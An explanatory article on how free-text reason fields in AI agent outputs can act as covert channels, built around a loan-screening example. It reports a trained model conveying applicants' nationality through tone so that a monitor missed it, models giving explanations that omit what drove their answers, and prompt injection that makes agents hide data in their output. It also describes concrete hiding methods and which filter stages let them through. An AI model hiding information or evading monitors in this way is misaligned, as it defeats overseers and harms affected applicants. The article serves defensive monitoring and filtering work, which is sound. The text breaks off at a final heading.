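# Free-text justification fields as covert channels in AI agent outputs

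## What a justification field is and how it can carry a second message

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often by calling other software. When a program has to act on what the agent decides, developers usually ask for the decision in a fixed format, such as a verdict, a score or a tool call (a request that some other piece of software run). This is a structured decision. Many developers also ask for a sentence or two of explanation, and the free-text entry that holds it is a justification field. A bank that screens loan applications with a model might receive this about a 38-year-old teacher:

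```
{
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "Income of $61,468 exceeds expenses of $61,113 by only $355 a year, which leaves little room to repay a $5,000 loan."
}
```

The verdict can take only two values, but the reason can be any string, and thousands of strings would explain this refusal equally well. If a reader knows how to interpret which one the model writes, the choice can carry information the bank never approved. The field is then a covert channel, which is a way of passing information through something not meant or not approved for that purpose. Hiding a message in text that looks ordinary to anyone who does not know the encoding is called steganography. The field can also reveal too much in plain words, without any encoding.

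### Who reads the reason

A reason string often has several readers. The bank's program may just store it in a log, while a second agent may use it to draft the letter to the applicant. If an outside vendor hosts the logs, the vendor can read it too, and a human auditor may read it months later. In a task with several steps, the model often receives its earlier output in its next prompt. Some systems add a reason entry to every tool call the agent makes.

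The risk depends on which of these readers sees the justification. Suppose the reason mentions that the teacher spends a third of her income at a fertility clinic. The bank's auditor already has her file and learns nothing new, but the same sentence in the vendor's log is a privacy breach. A hidden message has no effect unless some reader can decode it, and notes that a model leaves for itself are useless if it never sees them again. The bank therefore cannot judge how dangerous a string is without knowing where it goes.

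### Confinement, prisoners and secure steganography

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program doesn't pass any of the data to the program's owner. He observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike poor performance, which gives the customer wrong outputs as evidence.

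One of Lampson's examples resembles the loan reason. The program's owner must get a copy of the bill for its services, so a dishonest program can encode the customer's data in the bill. If the customer restricts the form of the bill, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits". To close it completely, Lampson proposed that the customer determine the bill himself from rates that the owner publishes in advance. The equivalent would be for the bank to write the reason itself, but then it would no longer have the model's explanation. Lampson also described a less demanding option, which is to tolerate some leakage but limit its rate.

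Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and used "covert" only for things never intended to carry information, such as a program's effect on the load of the computer. The term is now used more loosely, so a reason string that carries a second message counts as a covert channel even though the string itself is allowed. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) connects Lampson's problem to AI agents. Companies commonly check where an agent's messages go and whether they contain recognizable secrets such as passwords. Neither check stops data hidden in an ordinary-looking message to an approved address.

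In 1984 Gustavus Simmons added an inspector to the problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read everything in them. They have to hide the plan inside letters that look innocent. In the loan example, the warden is the bank's reviewer, who reads every reason and sees nothing odd. Simmons's warden can also alter the letters, just as the bank can rewrite reasons before passing them on.

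Christian Cachin's definition of secure steganography, in a 2004 journal article, sets out when the warden has no hope of noticing. Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent texts and P_S the distribution of texts with something hidden in them. Cachin measured the distance between the two by their relative entropy,

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. A scheme is ε-secure if this quantity is at most ε. At zero the two distributions are identical, the scheme is perfectly secure, and no statistical test on the text can do better than a guess, however much computing power the warden has.

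To apply the definition, the warden needs to know what innocent text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody has such a reference for language models' reasoning. Collecting a sample of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which texts are innocent, and normal text differs a good deal between models. Their argument concerns models' reasoning, but a bank would have the same problem with its archive of old loan reasons. It could compare them with reasons written by human loan officers, but a model's prose will also differ from theirs in harmless ways.

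### What the field may hold besides the reason

Lampson and Simmons both considered messages meant for another party. Metere describes how an agent could come to send one. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The agent then hides data in its permitted output, and an accomplice who can observe the output decodes it. The hiding places include invisible characters, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, the order of entries in a structured output, and the choice between synonyms. In the loan example, a planted instruction might make the model write "little room" when the applicant has large savings and "limited room" when she does not. The sender and the reader must share a code for this to work.

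In encoded reasoning, a model hides steps of reasoning in its own text and later uses them itself. Anwar and colleagues treat this as the special case in which one model is both the sender and the receiver. Suppose the bank forbids any use of nationality. A model that works in two steps could describe the finances of people of one nationality in a warmer tone than those of another, then act on the tone in the second step. The model doesn't have to agree on a code with anyone in advance, but it may not be able to read back a code it can write.

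The mention of the fertility clinic is an unintended disclosure, meaning information in plain words that the reader of the field should not have received. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), an evaluation of privacy leaks in agents, separates the sensitive items that an agent processes from those that someone can recover from its visible output. In the loan case, the model has to use the applicant's expenses to reach a verdict, but it does not have to print what she spent the money on. A search for hidden codes would miss the clinic sentence, but a person who knows what the vendor is allowed to see would catch it at once.

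### How much a choice can carry

In information theory, a choice among k equally likely options carries log₂(k) bits, so the verdict carries one bit if approvals and refusals are equally common. If the reason cites four facts (income, expenses, loan size and employment) and their order does not matter to the bank, the model can choose among 24 orders, which carries log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. If the model may also call the margin small, thin, modest or narrow, that choice adds 2 bits. Because the two choices are independent, there are 24 × 4 = 96 versions of the same reason, and choosing one carries about 6.6 bits. A nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, takes about 30 bits, so five loan reasons could secretly carry one.

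This sum assumes that the reader recovers every choice without error. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), a proposal for proving limits on what an agent can do, uses the general formula from information theory:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here X is what the sender wants to convey and Y is the output. H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the output beforehand, and H(Y|X), the noise, is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows X. Without noise, H(Y|X) is zero, and the capacity (the number of bits the channel can carry reliably) is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. Language models add noise because they usually pick their words partly at random. If chance flips a choice between two words one time in ten, that choice carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

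The number of possible outputs limits how much information a field can carry. A verdict of approve or deny can carry at most one bit, while a free string of 200 characters, with 95 printable characters to choose from at each position, can carry at most about 1,300 bits. A string that has to pass for a loan reason carries far less, and measuring how much less takes experiments on real text.

In practice, the capacity limit never quite reaches zero because, as Metere concedes, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Anwar and colleagues point out that one hidden bit can matter a great deal if a decision depends on it, while a large hidden message may be of no use to anyone. Whether a loan applicant is English or Welsh is a single bit, and if it determines who gets a loan, a limit of a few bits per message does not protect the applicant.

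### Reasons before and after the verdict

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. In the loan output above, the verdict comes before the reason, so the written reason cannot have shaped the refusal. The reason may still be accurate. It may also carry a message to someone else, or influence a later decision if the model reads it again. If the reason came first, the verdict could depend on it.

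Developers control the order through the output schema, which declares the types an output must have. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, models from Gemini 2.5 onward write the entries in the order of the schema. OpenAI's rule is the same, as a user points out in *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a thread on its developer forum. The user also complains that OpenAI's testing page sometimes rearranged the schema when he saved it, so a developer who wants the reason to come first may want to check the saved version. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Structured Outputs*, includes a worked algebra example in which the explanation of each step comes before the final answer.

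An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how far text written before a verdict can steer it. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed synthetic loan applications, including the one that supplied the teacher's figures above. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct verdict, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

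After ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. Its rewritten texts differed in tone by nationality. For a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, the model described $61,468 of income against $61,113 of expenses as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with identical figures, it wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". To test whether nationality drove the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct answer the same. The model's score fell sharply. When they instead trained the model so that the rewriting step earned no credit for the later verdict, the same change made almost no difference.

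One run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide its references to nationality. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model gained by mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone instead of stating it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

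At least at first, the tone also didn't depend on a secret code shared by writer and reader. Anwar and colleagues built a version of the task with a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and trained it to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. The original model, without this training, predicted the loan decision from these summaries correctly 88% of the time, as often as the trained model did. Neither could name the applicant's nationality from the summary. A second agent at the bank might therefore pick up the slant and act on it without anyone having intended that. Farquhar and colleagues found that with much longer training, their model moved to a better strategy that did depend on coordination between its two steps.

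### Output fields and private reasoning traces

Many models also write a private reasoning trace, working text that comes before the answer and that the bank's program usually never receives. Such a model can decide on the loan in the trace, then write the verdict and the reason in whichever order the schema requires. So even a reason written before the verdict may not have affected it, and the order of the entries shows only whether the reason could have done so.

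Researchers have studied hidden information in reasoning traces more than in output fields, and their results only partly apply to output fields. One reason is that encoded reasoning in a trace can help the model reach its answer, whereas a justification written after the verdict comes too late to help with it. So even if training pushes models toward encoded traces, it won't necessarily push them toward encoded justifications.

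Reassuring results on reasoning traces do not carry over well to justification fields either. Anwar and colleagues report from earlier work that models can reason in simple codes when instructed to, but get worse at it as the task becomes more complex. A message to another party, however, may require no reasoning in code. The model only has to choose "little" over "limited", which it can do even if it cannot do arithmetic in cipher.

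A hidden message can also be harder to test for in a justification field than in a reasoning trace. Anwar and colleagues propose a test that compares how useful a text is to a reader who knows the code and to an equally able reader who does not. The inspector must be able to show the text to both readers, safely observe what each does with it, and see the effect soon. A reasoning trace usually meets these conditions because the reader is the model itself, which acts on the trace immediately. If a loan reason goes to an outside vendor, the bank can copy the text but cannot watch what the vendor does with it, and the effect may come months later.

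The DeepMind loan experiment falls between the two settings. The model had no hidden scratchpad, and the monitor saw everything it wrote, as a bank's reviewer would see a justification field. But the model also used the rewritten application as notes for its next step, as it would use a trace. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reasons that are written before the verdict and feed into it. For reasons written afterwards, it shows that a model can slant a text according to a fact it never mentions, and that the slant can sway a later reader.

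## The case for asking for free-text reasons

A bank could remove most of the hidden channel in its loan reasons by asking the model only for a verdict. Developers would object that models answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning first. Auditors would object that a bare verdict gives them nothing to check, and the bank's lawyers would add that the bank has to explain refusals to applicants.

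### Writing the reason first

The best evidence on accuracy comes from hard problems. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) measured how much accuracy three open-weight models lose when they must answer without visible reasoning. The researchers told each model to give only its final answer and capped the length of its response. They compared this with giving the same model the problem and its earlier written reasoning, minus the line that stated the answer, and again asking for only the answer. Without the written reasoning, accuracy was 20 to 33 percentage points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 28 to 43 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The model had to answer immediately in both conditions, so the written reasoning made the difference. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers counted as wrong a few MATH-500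 responses that ran past the length limit while the model was reasoning despite the instruction.

This experiment resembles the use of a justification field more closely than most research on reasoning does. Zhou and May switched off the models' private reasoning traces wherever the provider allowed it, so they studied text that a user would see. But the result only supports asking for the reason before the verdict, since a reason written afterward cannot have shaped the verdict. When the reason comes first, the model can work out that the teacher has $355 a year to spare and use that figure in its decision.

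Even a reason that comes first may add little accuracy if the model has already reasoned in a private trace. A loan decision is also much easier than a GPQA question, so the bank would probably gain less than these figures suggest. The strongest models may also need written reasoning less than the models that Zhou and May tested. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites a recent finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve complex reasoning problems without writing out any steps. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, cites work from 2023 and 2025 in which asking for an explanation lowered accuracy.

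Developers also disagree about whether a strict output format makes models reason worse. Tam and colleagues raised the problem in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), and Will Kurt disputed their conclusions in a reply the same year. *DeputyDev* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for code review, cites a significant drop in reasoning ability under an enforced schema. It recommends that developers let the model reason freely and put the result into the schema in a separate step.

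*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a newer test of agents that take orders, found no statistically significant change in accuracy when software enforced a schema instead of a prompt merely asking for the right format. With the schema, accuracy went from 83.0% to 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b, from 31.3% to 30.7% for Qwen3-30B and from 31.7% to 36.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama also accepted orders unsafely less often, in 8.3% of cases with the schema compared with 13.3% without it.

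Taking an order requires less reasoning than answering a GPQA question, so this test doesn't rule out worse performance on harder tasks. It also compared formats, not the order of fields within a format. The case for putting the reason first therefore rests on how models generate text and on experiments like Zhou and May's, which remove the reasoning altogether.

### What a monitor gains from the reason

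If the bank stores only verdicts, it has to compare many applicants to find out whether nationality affects them. A reason that mentions nationality exposes the problem in a single case. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on AI safety, makes the same argument about reasoning traces. Models that exploit flaws in their training, manipulate data or follow instructions planted by an attacker often write in the trace that they are doing so, so a monitor that reads the trace could catch misbehavior that a monitor of actions would miss.

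Experiments partly support this. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to an agent's trace. Access helped when the agent's reasoning revealed a side task that its tool calls did not. The paper's main monitor still reads only actions, because traces are not always available or truthful.

Wang and her coauthors' experiment gives a more exact measure, also for traces. In one type of task, the prompt contains the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. The monitor has to judge whether the model's text admits to relying on that guess. Since the model would sometimes have found the answer anyway, the researchers first estimate how many of its correct answers the guess explains. Let X = 1 if the prompt contains the guess, Y = 1 if the answer is correct and Z = 1 if the monitor flags reliance on the guess. The minimum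 share of correct answers that depend on the guess is

R = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / P(Y=1 | X=1),

and the monitorability score is

min( P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R, 1 ).

If a model gets 40% of answers right without the guess and 80% with it, at least half of its correct answers with the guess depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of those correct answers scores 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

The researchers tested small models from ByteDance's Ouro family, which run their layers several times for each token, letting them compute more without writing more. They told the models to conceal the guess. At the default of four loops, the score from the 1.4-billion-parameter model's traces was still 77.9% on logic questions, 54.4% on engineering and 40.8% on science. At eight loops, the scores fell to 41.8%, 43.6% and 23.6%. In three other tasks, where the prompt contained a condition that the model should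 take into account, extra loops left the score from traces roughly unchanged but significantly lowered the score from actions alone. So more silent computation can make the trace less revealing, but on some tasks the trace remained useful to a monitor when the action became less so. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI has reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

These results concern reasoning traces, which reveal more than a justification field does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and compared their traces with the user-visible answers. A monitor that read only the answers missed 55.4% of the cases in which a model acknowledged the hint's influence in its trace. It missed more than 90% for Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, although some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers were cut short. Models rarely mentioned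 the hint in the answer but not in the trace (0.5%). A bank that can store both the trace and the reason field should therefore do so. If the model's vendor withholds the trace, the reason field is the only explanation the bank has.

However, monitors do not always perform better with more text. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that learned, through reinforcement learning, to generate reasoning that justified breaking a set of written rules. The researchers tested a small monitor with the rules and the model's final answer, then added the model's reasoning. In some cases, the monitor detected the violation from the answer alone but accepted the same answer after processing the reasoning. The number of such cases rose during training on every task studied. The paper notes that a larger monitor would cost too much to run on everything, and that a small one is unlikely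 to request help when it has accepted the reasoning as convincing.

The same could easily happen with a justification field, since its purpose is to make a decision look reasonable. A bank could guard against this by having the monitor judge each loan decision twice, first from the application and verdict alone, then with the reason added. If adding the reason changes the monitor's judgment from "violation" to "fine", a person should review the case.

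### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. According to the text of the regulation quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing credit score.

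Specific reasons need not be detailed. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. A notice to the teacher could probably just cite her expenses relative to her income, a phrase the bank could pick from a list.

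The accuracy requirement is harder to meet. A lender has to name the factor it actually used, even if that factor, such as "age of automobile", would puzzle the applicant. If an applicant passes an automated score and then fails a review of her record, the reasons have to come from the review. A bank that gives the review to a language model would therefore need some record of what the model relied on, because a plausible reason generated afterwards would not comply.

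The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two federal circulars on this point, from 2022 and 2023, as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The 2022 circular dealt with complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault, writing about the bureau's guidance, said a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In the 2023 circular, the CFPB considered whether lenders that use AI may choose reasons from its sample checklist even when none of them fits. It concluded, in a passage reproduced by Compliance Alliance, that giving overly broad or vague reasons breaks the law.

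Regulation B itself still applies. The CFPB amended it in April 2026, effective July 21, but the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists no change to denial notices. According to the summary, the amendment ends liability for practices that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and adds conditions for special-purpose credit programs.

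European data protection law requires more. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the teacher, that could mean saying how much lower her expenses would have had to be.

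The court also held that an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither is a detailed step-by-step description of the decision. The bank therefore probably could not meet its duty by sending the teacher the model's whole reasoning trace. It would need a short account in ordinary language, and a justification field could supply a first draft. If the bank believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

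The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (*Article 86*, European Commission online edition). The right covers most types of high-risk system in the Act's Annex III, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry's association notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

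Article 86 does not define "main elements". The European consumer organization BEUC proposes a demanding reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants the explanation to include the system's purpose, the specific personal data used and how that data led to the outcome, so that consumers can recognize a violation of their rights.

It is also unclear when the right takes practical effect. The AI Act began to apply generally on August 2, 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change that date, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpone the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, and do not name Article 86 among them. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The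 teacher might therefore have to wait until December 2027 to use the right, although the GDPR would already protect her if she lived in the EU.

The law thus gives the bank a strong reason to record why it refused a loan, but a weaker reason to let the model explain the refusal in free text. Under the American rule, the bank can just name a factor. The European rules call for a fuller explanation, but the model doesn't have to write it. All of these rules concern the real basis of the decision, which a model's explanation may not reveal.

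### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers have known since the early days of written reasoning that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that pushed them toward a particular answer, for example by including a series of examples in which the right option was always (A). The models followed the pattern but gave plausible reasons that did not mention it.

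Models trained to reason at length do better, but not reliably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Other tests have produced very different rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* classed only 11.8% of cases as unacknowledged, though the visible answers were much less candid than the reasoning traces.

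The rate at which a model acknowledges what influenced its answer can vary widely, even within one model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A bank therefore can't assume that the reasons its model gives for loan decisions are as honest as a published rate suggests. It would have to test, on its own applications, whether the model acknowledges the influences the bank cares about, such as nationality.

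A single explanation is also weak evidence about the model that wrote it. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. The position paper doubts that models' explanations reflect real introspection, and suggests that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason to please the user. The bank could ask its model about the teacher ten times, get ten refusals that cite her low margin, and still not know whether the margin decided the outcome. In the DeepMind loan experiment, the text cited real income and expenses, but nationality drove the verdict.

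### Uses for an incomplete reason

Defenders of free-text reasons can accept all this and still want to keep the field. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness (whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning) from monitorability (whether a monitor can use the text to tell that the model is doing something dangerous). A reason that omits half of what influenced a decision may still contain the one fact a monitor needs. Conversely, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable and faithful reasoning doesn't help with monitoring if the monitor fails to spot the danger in it.

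The most direct evidence for this reply comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested explanations written for users as well as reasoning traces. One model made decisions and explained them, and other models tried to predict its behavior with and without the explanations. The explanations made predictions more accurate for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. For example, a predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% has made a third of the possible improvement, and the best models in the study achieved about a third.

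The result shows that models' explanations usually contain some truth about how they decide. It is weaker evidence about the rare cases that worry an auditor most. Suppose a loan model uses the applicant's margin in nearly every case, but also marks down applicants of one nationality when the margin is close. An explanation that cites the margin would improve predictions of the model's decisions for most applicants while leaving out the discrimination.

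The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives a different reply that works for traces but not for late justifications. On a sufficiently hard task, a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, so it can't easily leave out the steps that matter. The model never needs a late justification to succeed, so it can leave anything out of it.

An auditor can still use a late justification by treating it as a claim to test. If the model refused the teacher because she has only $355 a year to spare, raising her income by $10,000 and changing nothing else should make approval more likely. The auditor can run both versions of the application many times, to allow for chance, and compare the results. If the refusal rate stays the same, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete. If the bank also has the trace, it can compare that with the justification. *Why Models Know But Don't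 Say* recommends flagging any difference between them as a possible omission.

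## The case for rewriting the text before it is passed on

The bank could also keep the free-text reason but never pass on the model's own wording. A trusted process would restate the content in other words and send only the new version to the letter-writing agent and the vendor. A good rewrite keeps the $355 margin and the claim that it explains the teacher's refusal, so an auditor can still test that claim. A reader can then learn nothing from the model's choice among the 96 versions of that reason, because the rewriter has chosen the wording anew.

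Rewriting can also destroy hidden messages that detection would miss. A filter that acts only on suspicious text would let through any message hidden with a scheme that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. Metere concludes that a defender should destroy the places where a message could be hidden without first deciding whether one is there. Cachin's guarantee covers only detection, so changing a few words can still destroy a message that is impossible to detect. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) connects the approach to network security, where "active wardens" standardize the parts of each data packet in which a sender could hide bits.

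### Cleaning that loses nothing

Canonicalization, the mildest form of rewriting, leaves every visible word unchanged. It puts a text into one standard form, for example by removing invisible characters and putting fields in a fixed order. This closes some surface channels, in which formatting or wording carries hidden information without changing the meaning.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that control layout and print nothing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters left no visible trace when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a data file. One character chosen from 130 carries about 7 bits, so five could carry a Social Security number in the reason given for a single loan decision. A human reviewer would not see these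 characters, but a program can delete them all.

A program can also replace look-alike letters with the letters they imitate, such as a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a". *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of tools that detect AI-written text, did this with a table of 47 pairs and also deleted invisible characters. Where the researchers had inserted invisible characters, cleaning restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because the cleaning also standardized characters that were in the originals.

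Spaces and field order are simpler to handle, because a program can reduce every run of spaces to one and sort the fields of a structured output. The order of ten fields could otherwise carry almost 22 bits. The sorting happens after the model finishes writing, so the bank can still have the model write the reason before the verdict. But sorting does not affect the order of the facts inside the reason, which can carry 4.6 bits in the loan example. To change that order, a program has to rewrite the sentence.

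Whether cleaning loses nothing depends on the language. Metere treats zero-width spaces as having no legitimate use in an agent's messages. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans the text of scanned books, notes that these spaces mark possible word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese. The project removes them anyway, because scanning software inserts them inconsistently. It keeps accents, dashes and curly quotes in the published text, and uses a harsher cleaning, which flattens quotes and line breaks, only for comparing passages internally. Metere's rule seems safe for loan reasons written in English, but a bank that prints customers' names in Cyrillic cannot convert every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one.

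The bank should also record what the cleaner removes. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in multi-stage AI systems, recommends comparing the raw and cleaned text and raising an alert if control or format characters have disappeared. A string of invisible characters in an English loan decision has few innocent explanations, so it may show that someone has tampered with the agent.

### The stages of an outbound filter

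Metere's filter combines cleaning with stronger measures. All outgoing text passes through one point, where each stage of the filter can let it through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. Metere's company, Enclawed, builds the software that the paper tests, so the results are not independent.

| Stage | Function |
|---|---|
| Canonicalizer | Removes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes, standardizes spacing and field order |
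| Taint tracker | Blocks passwords and values tagged as sensitive |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how much hidden data the text could hold |
| Replay sentinel | Flags messages that repeat earlier ones with cosmetic changes |
| Noise injector | Standardizes runs of spaces and punctuation |
| Semantic scrambler | Reduces synonyms, contractions and grammatical voice to one standard form |
| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the whole text |
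| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay |
| Behavioral invariants | Limit the rate and volume of messages and can fix the sending schedule |
| Cover traffic | Sends filler messages, as a separate service |

Canonicalization comes first so that every later stage works on normalized text. Otherwise, a search for passwords could miss one with an invisible character in the middle. The stages that measure or block suspicious content come before the ones that change wording, so that they assess what the agent tried to send. Timing comes last because the filter can schedule a message only once its content is final. The scanner's estimate also counts toward a limit on how much each recipient may receive.

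Metere recommends enforcing the lossless stages and the block on passwords from the first day. The other stages should at first only log what they would have done, because they could damage a legitimate table or block of code. To test this default setting and one that enforces every stage, Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in messages, and decoders that tried to recover them. In 20 trials per method, the default setting left no recoverable data in invisible characters, look-alike letters or field order. Data hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks of text got through in full, although the filter flagged every such message. These methods also failed when every stage was enforced.

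The result for spaces is odd because Metere says the canonicalizer handles spacing, and it was already running. A bank that relies on such a tool should run its own tests of each kind of cleaning.

The result for synonyms is also narrow, because the semantic scrambler applies fixed rules and can merge "little room" and "limited room" only if the rules cover that pair. Metere acknowledges that no finite set of rules can cover habits of phrasing or the order of clauses, and argues that a language model does better because it replaces all the wording. However, the benchmark leaves out the LLM scrambler, because its output varies and it needs a live model. The text being rewritten may also contain instructions that hijack the model. If the model is unavailable, the original text goes through unchanged, and a bank worried about leaks should reverse that default.

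Dimgba and Williams show why the bank should rewrite every reason instead of only the suspicious ones. They hid messages in the choice of synonyms in answers from two small open-weight models. When they rewrote every answer, the receiver recovered only one of 104 messages in full. When they rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector set to limit false alarms, the receiver recovered 103. A more sensitive setting blocked more messages but also altered 35 of 104 answers that contained no hidden message. These counts include only messages recovered in full, so fragments of the others may have survived.

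### Roger and Greenblatt's test of paraphrasing

Much of the case for rewriting with a language model goes back to *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). Its defense is a paraphraser, a separate model that rewords text while keeping its meaning. The paper mainly concerns encoded reasoning, which it also demonstrates in a trained model, but it tested paraphrasing on complete answers of the kind a user would see. The results are therefore evidence about output text, although those answers averaged roughly 750 to 1,300 characters and the teacher's loan reason has about 115.

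In the test, an encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. The paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder that knows the hiding method tries to recover the bits from the new version. Finally, GPT-4 judges the original and rewritten answers against a reference answer. This last step is needed because a paraphraser could remove all the hidden bits by returning a blank page.

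Roger and Greenblatt used 256 general instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 math problems from the AQUA-RAT dataset. Some of their hiding methods adapted watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's word choices so that software can later recognize the text. Others varied the opening of the answer, inserted the message as an invented name or acronym, or let the model devise its own method. GPT-4 wrote many of the answers, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them.

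The encoders could also run arbitrary programs and agree on secrets with the decoder in advance, advantages that a real model might lack. If paraphrasing stops these encoders, it should also stop a model that hides messages less skillfully.

### From success rate to bits

To estimate the capacity that remains after paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. Let n be the length of the message in bits and f the share of messages decoded perfectly. The estimate is

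C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

The formula assumes that a message either arrives intact or turns into one of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages at random. The two subtracted terms add up to the uncertainty that remains after decoding. For a 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in ten, the first term is 0.1 × log₂(10), or about 0.33 bits, and the second is about 27.14 bits. The capacity is then 30 − 0.33 − 27.14, or about 2.5 bits per answer.

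This average can make the risk look smaller than it is. If the message in this example were a Social Security number, one answer in ten would reveal the whole number. The receiver would not know at first which answer was correct, but could work it out if the agent sent the same number repeatedly, because the correct version would recur while the errors varied.

The formula also underestimates capacity because it counts only messages that are entirely correct, as Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge. If every 30-bit message arrived with exactly one wrong bit, f would be zero and the estimate would be almost zero, even though the receiver would have learned about 25 bits. The researchers checked the mathematics results with two other formulas, one of which counts nearly correct messages, and reached the same conclusions.

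### What paraphrasing removed

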